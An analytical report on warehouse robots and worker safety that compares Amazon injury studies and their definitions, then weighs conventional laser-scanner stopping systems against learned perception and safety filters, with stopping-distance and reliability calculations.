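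Learned control could make the choice of gap more important. Pickers may currently rest during accidental delays between shelves, and fleet-management software that predicts traffic jams well should leave fewer of these delays. Managers would have to deliberately set a longer gap to restore that rest.

### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that Amazon's injury rate has fallen since 2019. They agree that repetition, awkward postures and heavy lifting cause strains, which Amazon says made up about 57% of its recordable injuries in 2024. Neither side disputes that robots help each worker handle more goods.

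One disagreement is about which injuries count as serious. Amazon counts only lost-time injuries, while the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, also counts restricted-duty injuries. The table gives injury rates from the Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025), which uses the reports Amazon filed with the federal safety regulator for its US warehouses and delivery sites.

| Year | Lost-time | Restricted-duty | Other | All recordable |
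|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

The lost-time rate fell by more than half, but the restricted-duty rate rose by about a third, so the combined rate fell by only 5%. Injuries may have become less severe, or Amazon may have given light work to people who would previously have stayed at home. The average length of a lost-time case also fell, from 46 days to 28, which fits either explanation.

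The Nation (2024) reported that Amazon's safety report highlighted the lost-time rate and didn't address the restricted-duty rate. Amazon's representative called the reporting categories "subjective". If the categories are subjective, the large fall in lost-time injuries is also weaker evidence that the work has become safer.

The choice of starting year matters nearly as much. The Senate committee calculated that Amazon's US warehouses had 9.0 recordable injuries per 100 workers in 2019, 6.6 in 2020 and 6.5 in 2023. The rate therefore fell by more than a quarter between 2019 and 2023 but hardly changed after 2020. The committee calls 2019 an outlier because its rate was 24% higher than in 2017. The 2023 rate was about 10% lower than in 2017.

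But 2020 was unusual too, because Amazon relaxed its monitoring and discipline early in the pandemic. The Strategic Organizing Center's *The Injury Machine* links the return of these practices to a 20% rise in the injury rate in 2021. If the coalition is right, 2020 is evidence that a gentler pace prevents injuries, but it is a poor baseline for judging Amazon's later progress. The dispute over the starting year also matters less now, because Amazon reported a further 16% fall in its US warehouse injury rate in 2025, which puts the rate clearly below the 2020 level as well.

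The sides also use different comparisons. Amazon compares its warehouses with the national average injury rate for those with more than 1,000 employees, which was 5.4 in 2023, against 4.8 for warehouses of all sizes. The committee objects that only 40% of Amazon's warehouses are that large, and that Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people who work in US warehouses of that size, so it is largely comparing itself with itself. Amazon replies that its warehouses have 1,400 employees on average. Both claims about size can be true, since a few very large sites can raise the average. The coalition, which leaves Amazon out of the comparison group, found 5.9 lost-time and restricted-duty injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's warehouses in 2024 and 3.0 at all others.

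None of these comparisons isolates the effect of robots, because Amazon also differs from other companies in how it manages people and records injuries. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* looks at Amazon's robotic sites. Comparing them with Amazon's other sites removes the differences between companies, but the jobs still differ, because Amazon uses robots at warehouses that store smaller items, while workers at many of its other sites handle bulkier goods. A better test would follow sites before and after they get robots, and compare them with similar sites that don't get any.

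The hardest disagreement to settle is whether the pace of work can be separated from the robots. There are good reasons to think it can. Managers can space out the arrival of shelves, and the committee found intense pressure to work fast at sites that had no robots. The number of injuries also changes at times when the robots presumably stay the same. The Strategic Organizing Center counted 770 lost-time and restricted-duty injuries at Amazon in the week before its Prime Day sale in July 2024, and 1,032 in the week of the sale. These are totals rather than rates, so longer hours and extra staff may explain some of the 34% increase.

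Critics can answer that companies buy robots largely to get more out of each hour of work. ITIF's case for robots centers on productivity. An employer that turned all the time saved into rest would give up much of the financial return, so a slower pace may be unattractive to employers even if it is technically easy.

A legal case in Washington state left the question open. The state had accused Amazon of knowingly exposing workers to strain injuries, and in 2024 a judge threw out the citations. According to Amazon, the judge found that the state had not established that the company's pace of work was hazardous, and an appeal upheld the decision. The state's failure to prove a hazard doesn't mean that the pace is safe.

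If employers can separate the pace of work from the use of robots, they can keep the robots and limit the repetitions, for example with longer pauses between shelves or more job rotation. If commercial pressure ties the two together, a safety assessment of a new robot should cover both the robot's movements and the number of items per hour its owner will expect from the person beside it.

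## Two views of whether learned control can be trusted to protect people

People near a moving robot rely on it to stop before it reaches them, and engineers disagree about whether learned control should have any part in stopping it. One view is that a trained model may choose routes and grasps, but a separate, conventionally engineered system must stop the robot. The other is that learned components can protect people better, because they can tell a person from a pallet and anticipate where the person will walk. Both sides accept that trained models make mistakes, so the main dispute is whether anyone can prove that dangerous mistakes are rare enough.

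### The case for a separate system

Michael Bearman argues for separation in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*. Bearman is the chief administrative and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, a robot maker, according to MarketScale's *Robot Safety Is a Survival Skill, Not a Perk*, and has no objection to learned control that navigates a building or steers robots around congestion. The objection is to letting it decide when a robot stops:

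1. Nobody can predict how a trained model will behave in every unusual situation.
2. Warehouses produce unusual situations all the time, such as a misplaced ladder, a change in lighting or a worker wearing headphones.
3. A vehicle may weigh 3,000 pounds, so a single error can injure someone.
4. The system that stops the robot must therefore follow fixed rules that engineers can check, and must work even when the navigation software has misread the scene or failed.

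The argument depends on the navigation software and the stopping system failing independently, not on Bearman's comparison of navigation errors to a chatbot's made-up answers. Suppose the navigation software steers towards a person once in 1,000 hours, and the stopping system fails to respond once in 10,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, they coincide about once in 10 million hours. If both systems rely on the same camera, one dirty lens can cause both failures at once, and the two rates can no longer simply be multiplied.

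The usual separate system is a safety laser scanner. It sends out a pulse of light and times the reflection, so a reflection that returns after 20 nanoseconds comes from an object 3 metres away. A rotating mirror sweeps the beam across a horizontal plane near the floor, and engineers mark out part of that plane as the protective field. Anything that enters the field, whether a leg or a cardboard box, triggers a protective stop.

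SICK, which manufactures these scanners, explains in *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021) that earlier vehicles had a bump strip that stopped them on contact, so they had to travel slowly enough not to hurt anyone they touched. A scanner detects people well ahead of the vehicle, which allows much higher speeds. By default, it reacts only when it detects an object on two successive rotations of its mirror. In dusty places, engineers can require more rotations to prevent false stops, but this also delays necessary stops.

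### How large the protective field must be

If a robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, it covers 0.45 metres before the brakes act and 0.75 metres while braking. It therefore stops in 1.2 metres and 1.3 seconds. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.1 metres in that time, so the field must reach 3.3 metres ahead for the robot to be stationary when they meet.

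| | At 1.5 m/s | At 0.75 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the brakes act | 0.45 m | 0.23 m |
| Braking distance | 0.75 m | 0.19 m |
| Time to stop | 1.3 s | 0.8 s |
| Distance a person walks in that time | 2.1 m | 1.3 m |
| Field needed if the person stands still | 1.2 m | 0.4 m |
| Field needed if the person keeps walking | 3.3 m | 1.7 m |

Halving the speed cuts the robot's own stopping distance by about two-thirds, but it also slows deliveries. Suppose each trip involves 60 metres of driving and 40 seconds of loading and unloading. At full speed the robot makes 45 trips an hour, and at half speed it makes 30, so the warehouse would need 50% more robots to move the same goods. Slowing down only for the 10 metres nearest to pedestrian crossings has a much smaller effect, reducing the total by about three or four trips an hour.

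SICK advises keeping the scanner's field as small as the application safely allows, because a vehicle with a long field needs more clear space around it and stops more often for people and objects it would not have hit. Scanners can store several fields and switch between them according to the vehicle's measured speed. They can also have an outer warning field that slows the vehicle, so people rarely reach the inner field that stops it.

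The walking speed in this calculation comes from the practice for fixed machines. Keyence's *Laser Scanner Installation and Safety Distance* gives the formula from the standard ISO 13855:

S = K × T + C + A

Here S is the safety distance, K is a person's approach speed, T is the total time to stop, and C and A are added margins. Engineers commonly set K at 1.6 metres per second for someone walking.

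The standard for driverless industrial trucks requires less. According to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a truck has to stop before it or its load touches a stationary person. The 2020 edition didn't cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. SICK's scanner manual, *outdoorScan3 Core I/O* (2022), likewise takes into account only the vehicle's speed, on the assumption that the person "recognizes the danger and stands still". ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023) has since replaced the 2020 edition and adds a list of significant hazards that the standard doesn't cover.

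On those assumptions, the example robot needs a field of 1.2 metres plus some margins, rather than 3.3 metres. The SICK manual adds 35 centimetres if a reflector is nearby, and a further allowance if the vehicle could run over a foot, because the scanner detects the leg above the foot. *What the laser scanner senses*, from DGUV, the German accident insurers' federation, warns that detection is very imprecise at the edges of the zone, which is another reason for margins.

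The difference matters when someone doesn't notice the robot. If a person walks towards it while looking at a handheld scanner, and its detection field reaches only 1.2 metres, they collide about 0.4 seconds after detection. The robot has barely begun to brake and is still moving at almost 1.4 metres per second, even though every part of the stopping system has worked as designed. This risk comes from automation in general, since the distances are the same whether a trained model or a fixed program is steering.

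### Where a separate stop falls short

An extremely reliable scanner can still miss hazards above the plane it scans. Suppose a robot carries a tabletop that sticks out 60 centimetres in front of it. If the scanner's protective field is only long enough for the chassis to stop just short of someone's legs, the tabletop will hit them first. Engineers can lengthen the field for every trip, forbid overhanging loads, or measure each load before the robot leaves. These are all conventional solutions, but each depends on someone having anticipated the problem.

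Raised forks are harder to detect. If a forklift stands in the aisle with its forks at chest height, a scanner near the floor may detect nothing in the gap beneath them, and a tall robot can drive into the forks and knock a load onto someone. A second scanner mounted higher or a sensor that measures the space in three dimensions would help, and neither requires a trained model. But in a crowded area, a three-dimensional sensor also detects shelves, cables and the robot's own arm, so a simple rule such as "stop if anything is there" may stop the robot constantly.

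Cutting the power makes a wheeled robot safe because it comes to rest and stays there, but a two-legged robot without power falls. EHS Today points out that it may fall beside a worker or an exit, and that such robots weigh up to 150 pounds. To stop without falling, the robot has to keep its motors running and balance, at least until it can crouch or sit down. The software that keeps it balanced is therefore part of the safety function.

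If that software is a trained model, the separation Bearman wants is no longer possible. A separate system can tell the robot to stop, but the robot still depends on learned control to stop safely. The site could still keep people farther from the robot than its height, or use a machine with a wheeled base. EHS Today notes that many of the humanoid robots in pilot programmes run entirely on AI and that safety standards for them are still at an early stage.

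### The case for learned protection

The first argument for learned protection is that alarms lose their value when most of them are false. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nobody’s Perfect* (2026) applies this to human forklift drivers on sites with too many competing signals, and recommends computer vision that can distinguish pedestrians at risk from background activity. With driverless robots, the problem is unnecessary stoppages. If a robot halts for every stray box, the people who run it get tired of the interruptions, and managers have a reason to shrink its protective field.

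Another argument for learned control is that it could anticipate what people will do. The example robot needs between 1.2 and 3.3 metres depending on what the person does next, but a laser scanner with one field has to use the same distance for everyone. A model that correctly predicts people's movements could keep the field short for someone working at a bench, extend it for someone walking towards the robot, and slow the robot before a person emerges from behind a shelf.

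*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026), a set of slides on mobile robots, limits a robot's speed only near people. The robot may travel at up to 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre, and it must always stay farther away than its braking distance. With the reaction time and brakes from the earlier example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second stops in about 0.6 metres. If the person keeps walking towards it, the gap must be about 2.2 metres, slightly more than the 2 metres at which the speed limit begins. The limits also work only if the robot can recognise people, because otherwise it has to slow down for everything.

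The risk from a learned component depends heavily on whether it can only make the robot more cautious or can also make it less cautious. If a camera slows the robot when it recognises a person, and a scanner still stops the robot for anything in its field, people are no worse protected when the camera misses someone than they were without it. If the camera can switch the scanner off, misclassifying one leg as a pallet can injure someone. The first arrangement provides many of the benefits of learned protection, but it can't remove unnecessary stops, because that requires overriding the scanner.

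### How a safety filter limits a learned controller

A safety filter lets a learned controller choose most of the robot's movements but changes any command that would break a safety limit. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, set out the mathematics behind many such filters. The state *x* describes the robot at one moment, including its position and speed. The command *u* is what the controller asks for next, and the function *f* gives the state that results. A set of states *A* is control invariant if

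∀*x* ∈ *A*, ∃*u* ∈ *U*(*x*): *f*(*x*, *u*) ∈ *A*

where *U*(*x*) contains the commands that the robot can carry out in state *x*. In words, from every state in the set there is at least one possible command that keeps the robot in the set. If the set contains no collisions and the robot starts inside it, the robot never has to leave it and therefore never has to collide.

The condition rules out states that are harmless at the moment but already beyond rescue. A robot half a metre from a person and travelling at 1.5 metres per second hasn't hit anyone yet, but no command can now stop it in time. For a robot driving straight at a stationary person, the safe set contains every combination of distance *d* and speed *v* for which

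*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, as in the stopping distance.

At each step the filter considers the commands that keep the robot in the set and picks the one closest to the learned controller's choice. Suppose the controller asks for 2 metres per second. With 3 metres of clearance, the filter passes the command unchanged, because the robot could stop in 1.9 metres. At 1.5 metres it lowers the speed to about 1.7 metres per second, and at 1.2 metres to 1.5. A protective field is a cruder version of the same idea, since it changes no commands until something enters the field, then replaces them all with full braking.

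The condition is stricter when people are moving, because the robot needs a command that keeps it in the safe set whatever a person does next, within a limit such as a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. No robot can prevent a person from walking into it, so the aim must be for it to have stopped by the time they touch. For the example robot, this again gives a distance of 3.3 metres.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares the guarantees that different kinds of learned control provide. It lists "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the robot's motion, in which a controller learns by trial and error. When learned controllers do have guarantees, these often come from something other than the learning itself, such as a safety filter or the structure of a conventional controller whose settings were tuned with data.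 Such a guarantee would hold even if the learned part performed badly.

Engineers can work out the safe set by hand for a cart that brakes in a straight line, but usually not for an arm with six joints, where braking one joint affects the others. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the set, but Lunardi and colleagues warn that all safety guarantees are lost if the learned set is not exactly control invariant.

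Simply making the learned set smaller than the true one doesn't help. Suppose the learned set contains only states in which the robot is moving towards a person at more than 1 metre per second and still has room to stop. Every state in the set is safe, but the robot can't stay in it, because it must eventually slow down or run out of room. A filter that relies on this set will reach a point where no command keeps the robot in the set, and it will then have no basis for choosing one.

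Lunardi and colleagues describe two ways to check a learned set after training, both with drawbacks. One estimates how sharply the network's output can change, which is difficult and often leads to overly cautious limits. The other searches for violations with an optimisation that needs exponentially more computation as the number of neurons grows. They propose relaxing the condition so that the robot may leave the set for a limited number of steps as long as it can return. In some versions, a prepared manoeuvre brings the robot to a safe halt if the controller fails to find a solution. In simulations of a six-joint arm, this approach led to fewer violations than existing methods, but it was not proven to prevent them all.

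A safety filter also depends on accurate information about where people are. If the perception system places someone a metre farther away than they are, even a perfect safe set permits a collision. The filter addresses the objection that a learned controller's commands are unpredictable, but if it relies on a learned detector, the same objection applies to the detector's outputs.

### A factory that used both

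Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, used learned components both to control the task and to protect people. The team works at Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker, and tested the system on the company's own production line in Pohang. Two robot arms picked up electric motors, pushed three cables into each one and soldered the cables. People had done this by hand because the cables bend and the holes leave less than a millimetre of clearance.

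A conventional program decided the order of the steps, and the arms repeated fixed movements wherever the work was predictable. Trained models handled grasping the motors, inserting the cables and positioning the soldering iron. Each task needed less than 20 minutes of real-world data, mostly from people steering the arms by remote control. The team had also tried having the robot learn cable insertion by trial and error on the real equipment, but this repeatedly damaged the cables and the tip of the soldering iron. Learning from demonstrations avoids that trial and error, which is an advantage where a robot might injure a person.

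The system ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes, not counting three stoppages, and produced 108 motors. It took 159 seconds per motor, excluding pauses for safety, compared with 141 for experienced workers. It correctly inserted and soldered 322 of the 324 cables, a success rate of 99.4%. Both failures involved a black cable, and each motor has only one, so two motors needed a repair. In each case the cable briefly bounced into the right position, and the trained model signaled success before the cable slipped back. The team later added a rule that success must last half a second, which required no retraining.

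There was no fence, and people approached every 12 to 15 minutes to bring parts or collect motors. Several layers protected them:

- A laser sensor measured the surroundings in three dimensions. Ten times a second, a trained network estimated which parts of the space around the robot were occupied by something other than the robot itself.
- The robot stopped if the network found an obstacle in the inner zone. If it found one only in the outer zone, which extended 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table, the robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed.
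- A conventional controller enforced the speed limits on each joint.
- A collision stop built into the robot would halt it after contact. The work that Kim and colleagues cite for this describes a deep-learning method, so the collision stop may not be a fully conventional backup.

The network learned to recognise obstacles from simulated boxes of random sizes, which stood in for people. Its real-world training data were less than eight minutes of recordings with nobody present, which taught it to ignore things like loose cables and the robot's tubing. It responded to workers throughout the run. But the evaluation measures how much the monitor reduced production time, not how often it failed to detect someone, which matters most for safety.

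Kim and colleagues replayed sensor recordings from the production of ten motors to estimate how much their monitor would lengthen production. The increase was 9%, compared with 23% for a rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of the table. An earlier rule-based monitor had produced many false alarms in the cluttered workspace. However, the trained network could slow the robot down, while the rule could only stop it. Conventional scanners can also have a zone that slows the machine, so some of the saving may come from the extra zone and not from learning.

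The team also calculated how hard the robot arms could hit someone at the reduced speed. The faster arm carried up to 0.295 joules of energy, which is below the limits they used for a person's hand (0.49), arm and chest, but 2.7 times the limit for the face (0.11). They considered contact with the head unlikely because the robot arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, but a worker bending down to pick up a cable could easily bring their head to that height. The team also assumed a blunt impact, but one robot arm holds a hot soldering iron.

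Reducing the speed to about 43% of normal would bring the energy within the limit for the face. Engineers could do this in the conventional controller without retraining the network. Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system. The five-hour run is good evidence that learned and conventional parts can do useful work together near people, but it is far too short to establish how safely they do it.

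### What counts as proof

Safety engineers grade a safety function by how often it fails in a way that leaves people unprotected, which they call a dangerous failure. The grades, called performance levels, run from a, the least reliable, to e, the most reliable. Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* gives the range for level d as at least one dangerous failure per 10 million hours but fewer than one per million hours. A failure counts as dangerous even if nobody is hurt, such as when a scanner stops working for a minute while the aisle is empty.

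TÜV Rheinland reports that the truck standard requires at least level d for detecting people and controlling the brakes, but sets no level for steering. According to SICK, level d is also the highest that a safety function can reach with this type of laser scanner. A learned detector that replaced the scanner would therefore have to match level d, but would not have to be perfect.

One way to show this is to run the system and count the failures. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is

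e^(−λ*T*)

At one failure per million hours, the probability of seeing no failures falls to 5% after about 3 million hours. Someone who sees none in that time can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below one per million hours. A single robot working 20 hours a day would need about 410 years to complete this test, and 1,000 robots would need 150 days. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 237 days for the 1,000 robots.

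By the same calculation, 5 hours and 10 minutes without a dangerous failure is compatible with one every 1.7 hours. Any system would be equally unproven after so short a time, so this is not a criticism of the monitor in the motor factory.

Manufacturers don't usually test scanners for 3 million hours either. Keyence's *PL Parameters* lists what engineers assess instead: the structure of the system, the average time before its components fail dangerously, the share of those failures it detects itself, and the chance that one cause disables several parts at once. If a component fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and automatic checks catch 99% of those failures in time to stop the machine, an undetected dangerous failure happens only once in 10 million hours. IFA (2017) explains the procedure with worked examples of control systems, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) offers more precise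 calculations.

Supporters of learned protection can fairly object that it is inconsistent to demand millions of hours from a neural network while accepting a calculation for a scanner. But the calculation works because engineers know how components wear out and can design checks for that wear. A network can fail to detect a crouching person while every component works normally, so the hardware checks find nothing wrong. The failure also recurs whenever someone crouches in the same way under the same light, rather than occurring at random. The calculations in the 2026 report assume constant failure rates, and ISO leaves users to verify that the assumption fits their system.

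This weakens the test as well as the calculation. A thousand robots running the same model for 150 days provide 3 million operating hours, but they share blind spots. A test from March to August will include few people in bulky winter coats, and when winter comes, all the robots may start missing them in the same week. Hours spent in empty aisles add to the total without testing detection. Someone also has to notice each miss, which is difficult when it causes no collision.

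The situations that matter most for safety are the rarest in the data. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) report in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that records of failures and near misses are scarce for robots controlled by vision-language-action models. Test engineers can stage such situations with dummies, but they can stage only the ones they think of.

Engineers need much less evidence if the learned component only adds protection. Suppose that in a million robot-hours there are 100 dangerous encounters that the scanner can't detect, such as those with raised forks. A camera that catches 90% of them reduces the number to ten. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%, engineers need only 29 staged encounters without a miss, provided that these resemble the real ones. The camera can be far less reliable than level d and still prevent most of these incidents,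 because the scanner still protects against the hazards it can detect.

Level d describes how often the stopping system fails to do what its designers intended, not how safe people are overall. The designers may have chosen a 1.2-metre field on the assumption that everyone stands still. A conventional system can therefore have a well-established failure rate and still leave out common hazards, while a learned one may cover those hazards but have an unknown failure rate. The case for a separate system is strongest where the hazard is simple and well understood, such as a person's legs in front of a cart, and weakest where the stopping system can't detect the hazard or where stopping causes one.

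### Whether a model update restarts the count

If the evidence for a learned detector consists of hours without failure, then on a strict view each model update resets the count to zero, because the earlier hours belong to the old model. An operator that retrains every 90 days would then collect only 1.8 million hours per version from its 1,000 robots. Even with no failures, that would support a limit of about 1.7 dangerous failures per million hours, which is level c, so no version could reach level d.

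One reply is that most of the old evidence should still count if the update is small. This is reasonable for average performance, but an average can hide worse performance in some situations, as with Amazon's grasp-scoring models. A slightly worse grasp doesn't hurt anyone, but a detector that has improved on average and now misses people who are kneeling is more dangerous to them. It is also hard to justify any figure for how much of the old evidence to keep.

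Engineers can partly check a new model by running it on stored sensor data and examining the cases where it disagrees with the old one. This works better for detectors than for route planners, because changing a route changes the traffic that follows, while the people in a recording were there whether or not the detector found them. But replay covers only situations that have already occurred, and comparing the two models won't reveal a person both of them miss.

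Another option is to run the new model on working robots for the full 150 days without letting it control anything, while the old model and the scanner continue to protect people. The model protecting people would then always be at least five months old, and the site might have changed its layout or uniforms before a new model took over.

The remaining reply is to keep learned models out of the safety function, or to put them behind a filter with a fixed safe set. Operators could then update task control as often as they liked without restarting the count for the scanner or the filter. They would still have to check that each update respects the assumptions behind the stopping system. If a new model drives the example robot at 2 metres per second instead of 1.5, the robot needs 1.9 metres to stop. Unless the safety system also limits the robot's speed or lengthens the scanner's field, the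 robot will hit a person standing 1.2 metres ahead, even though the scanner is unchanged.

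## Whether injuries rise or fall where robots are installed

Studies of Amazon's warehouses seem to disagree on whether robots increase injuries. Reveal, an investigative newsroom, found that serious injuries were 50% more common at robotic sites than at conventional ones from 2016 to 2019, as Engadget reported. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found that severe injuries were 40% less common at robotic sites and non-severe ones 77% more common. Both comparisons use data from 2021 or earlier and mainly cover robots that carry shelves to workers. Amazon announced its learned model for managing those robots only in 2025, so the findings concern automation in general rather than learned control specifically.

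### What each study compared

Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres had a higher rate of serious injuries than its other centres in every year from 2016 to 2019, according to internal company records obtained by Reveal. The records covered more than 150 centres, according to Reveal's *What are injury rates like at Amazon warehouses?* (2020). Reveal counted an injury as serious if the worker needed time off or restricted duties. It left out any site with 200,000 hours of work or fewer in a year, the equivalent of 100 full-time workers, because a few injuries at a small site can produce a very high rate. The centres had 14,000 serious injuries in 2019, or 7.7 per 100 workers, up by a third since 2016, according to the copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database.

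*Primed for Pain* (2021), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition, used the reports that Amazon files with the federal safety regulator, and the same definition of a serious injury. It compared only centres that ship small and medium-sized items, which partly answers the objection that conventional sites handle bulkier goods. In 2019 the robotic centres had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, about 54% more than the 5.1 at conventional ones. The analysis included 46 robotic and 20 conventional centres, and left out 34 whose status the coalition couldn't establish. It covers many of the same injuries as Reveal's analysis and relies largely on Reveal's list of which sites had robots, so it doesn't independently confirm Reveal's result.

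Burtch and colleagues studied more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer*, an article from Greenwood's employer, George Mason University, describes severe injuries as those that made people miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but not to missed work.

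| Study | Years | What it counts | Robotic sites compared with conventional ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 2016–2019 | "Serious": lost-time and restricted-duty injuries | 50% more |
| Strategic Organizing Center | 2019 | "Serious": lost-time and restricted-duty injuries | 54% more |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | "Severe": lost-time injuries | 40% fewer |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | "Non-severe": injuries without missed work | 77% more |

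If a shoulder injury moves a picker to checking labels for three weeks, the first two studies therefore classify it as serious and the third as non-severe.

### How much the definitions explain

The coalition's figures for 2021 make it possible to sort the same injuries both ways. In *The Injury Machine*, the Strategic Organizing Center compared 55 robotic centres with 14 conventional ones:

| Injuries per 100 workers, 2021 | Conventional | Robotic | Difference |
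|---|---|---|---|
| Lost-time | 1.5 | 1.6 | +7% |
| Restricted-duty | 3.5 | 4.9 | +40% |
| Other recordable | 0.7 | 0.9 | +29% |
| All recordable | 5.7 | 7.3 | +28% |

The coalition's text describes 7.3 and 5.7 as rates of serious injury, but its breakdown shows that they include other recordable cases. The rates for serious injuries alone are about 6.5 at the robotic sites and 5.0 at the others, a difference of 30%. Burtch and colleagues define severe injuries as those that cause lost time. By that definition, severe injuries were about 7% more common at the robotic sites, which could be little more than rounding, and non-severe injuries were 38% more common. Non-severe injuries therefore account for nearly all of the difference. This fits the rise in non-severe injuries that Burtch and colleagues found, but the table doesn't show the 40% drop in lost-time injuries that they also found.

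Their two percentages also don't settle whether injuries rise overall, because that depends on the mix a site starts with. If a conventional warehouse has 3 severe and 3 non-severe injuries per 100 workers, applying the percentages gives 1.8 and 5.3, so the total rises from 6 to 7.1. If it starts with 5 severe and 1 non-severe, they become 3.0 and 1.8, and the total falls to 4.8. With *S* severe and *N* non-severe injuries, the total stays the same when

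0.40 × *S* = 0.77 × *N*

and it rises once *N* is more than about 0.52 × *S*. Robots with identical effects could therefore raise total injuries at one warehouse and lower them at another.

Amazon's own mix of lost-time and restricted-duty injuries changed greatly during these years. The first three columns below come from the Strategic Organizing Center's *In Denial* (2023), which counts injuries across Amazon's US warehouses and delivery sites. The last column shows how the combined number would change if lost-time injuries fell by 40% and restricted-duty injuries rose by 77%.

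| Year | Lost-time injuries | Restricted-duty injuries | Change in the combined number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7,626 | 2,171 | 14% lower |
| 2018 | 9,432 | 2,389 | 16% lower |
| 2019 | 11,995 | 6,429 | 1% higher |
| 2020 | 11,084 | 13,905 | 25% higher |
| 2021 | 11,839 | 22,162 | 36% higher |
| 2022 | 9,326 | 27,161 | 47% higher |

The figures for 2017 to 2019 come out between a 16% decrease and a 1% increase, whereas they should come out near Reveal's 50% increase if definitions were the whole explanation. The calculation is rough because Amazon's totals already include robotic sites. But if Burtch and colleagues are right, conventional sites alone would presumably have had relatively more lost-time injuries, which would widen the mismatch.

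The definitions can therefore explain why only Burtch and colleagues report any decrease, but not why Reveal's increase is so large. The remaining disagreement must come from differences in sites and methods. Reveal and the coalition compared rates directly, while Burtch and colleagues used a statistical design meant to remove some of the other differences between warehouses.

"Non-severe" is also a questionable label for injuries that can last for months. In 2020 Amazon recorded about 890,000 days of restricted duty and about 503,000 days away from work, according to the coalition's 2021 report. Some of the restricted days were for people who had first been off work, so these totals don't give an exact average for each type of injury. But a study that counted only missed days would overlook most of the time that injured workers couldn't do their normal jobs.

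### What the busiest weeks add

A direct comparison of injury rates can't separate the effect of robots from the effects of other differences between robotic and conventional warehouses, such as newer buildings or less experienced staff. In the 2023 working paper, Burtch and colleagues used a triple-difference design, which subtracts some of these differences. They also used Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays, when orders surge at both kinds of warehouse.

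In an invented example, non-severe injuries rise during a sale from 10 to 16 a week at the robotic sites and from 8 to 10 at the conventional ones. Comparing each group with its own ordinary weeks removes any permanent difference between the groups and leaves increases of 6 and 2. Subtracting 2 from 6 removes the effect the sale has on every warehouse and leaves an additional increase of 4 injuries a week at the robotic sites.

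Those 4 extra injuries might still have nothing to do with the pace that robots set. Robotic sites may take on more temporary workers for the sale, and new workers get hurt more often in all sorts of ways. A third comparison can help with this. If severe injuries also rose by 1 more at the robotic sites than at the others, that increase is an estimate of what the extra staff would do, and

(6 − 2) − 1 = 3

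injuries remain to be explained by something that affects strains in particular.

Burtch and colleagues found that the excess of non-severe injuries at robotic sites was greatest during Prime Day and the winter holidays, and concluded that the faster pace of work was at least partly responsible. This seasonal pattern is better evidence about pace than a comparison of annual averages, because a building's age and layout stay the same when demand peaks.

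The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites described the work as "not physically exhausting" and better than at older centres. They also described burnout, having to pick two to three times as many items in some cases, and a routine so repetitive that they would "zone out". The posts can't be used to measure how often people get hurt, because nobody knows how workers who post differ from those who don't. But the same workers describe both effects, less physical exhaustion and more repetition, which makes it less likely that the injury figures are a statistical accident.

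Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, provides a rare comparison from outside Amazon. More than 1,500 hourly workers answered a survey at 16 fulfilment centres run by one US retailer, where people do the same work with robots, conveyors or hand-pulled carts. Workers at the robotic sites reported less control over their work and lower job satisfaction than those with carts. Their answers were similar to those of workers with conveyors, a much older technology. The survey measured job quality, not injuries, but it suggests that what workers dislike about robots isn't unique to robots, let alone to learned control.

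### Whether a change in recording could produce the same pattern

The most serious alternative explanation is a change in how Amazon handles injured workers. In 2018 the company introduced a programme that created light work for people too badly hurt to do their normal jobs. Between 2018 and 2022 the share of serious injuries that Amazon recorded as lost-time fell from 80% to 26%.

Such a change could in principle produce both of the percentages in the study. For example, if warehouses had 100 severe and 52 non-severe injuries, and managers found light duties for 40 workers who would otherwise have stayed at home, the counts would become 60 and 92. Severe injuries would fall by 40% and non-severe injuries would rise by 77%, but the number of people hurt would still be 152.

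This would distort the comparison only if robotic sites adopted the programme earlier or used it more. An internal email quoted in *In Denial* gives some reason to suspect that they did. In it, the safety director for Amazon's robotic warehouses wrote that extending the programme to all fulfilment centres could cut lost-time injuries and compensation costs by 70%. This implies that only some centres had the programme then, and the director was responsible for the robotic ones. Each site's adoption date would show how much this matters.

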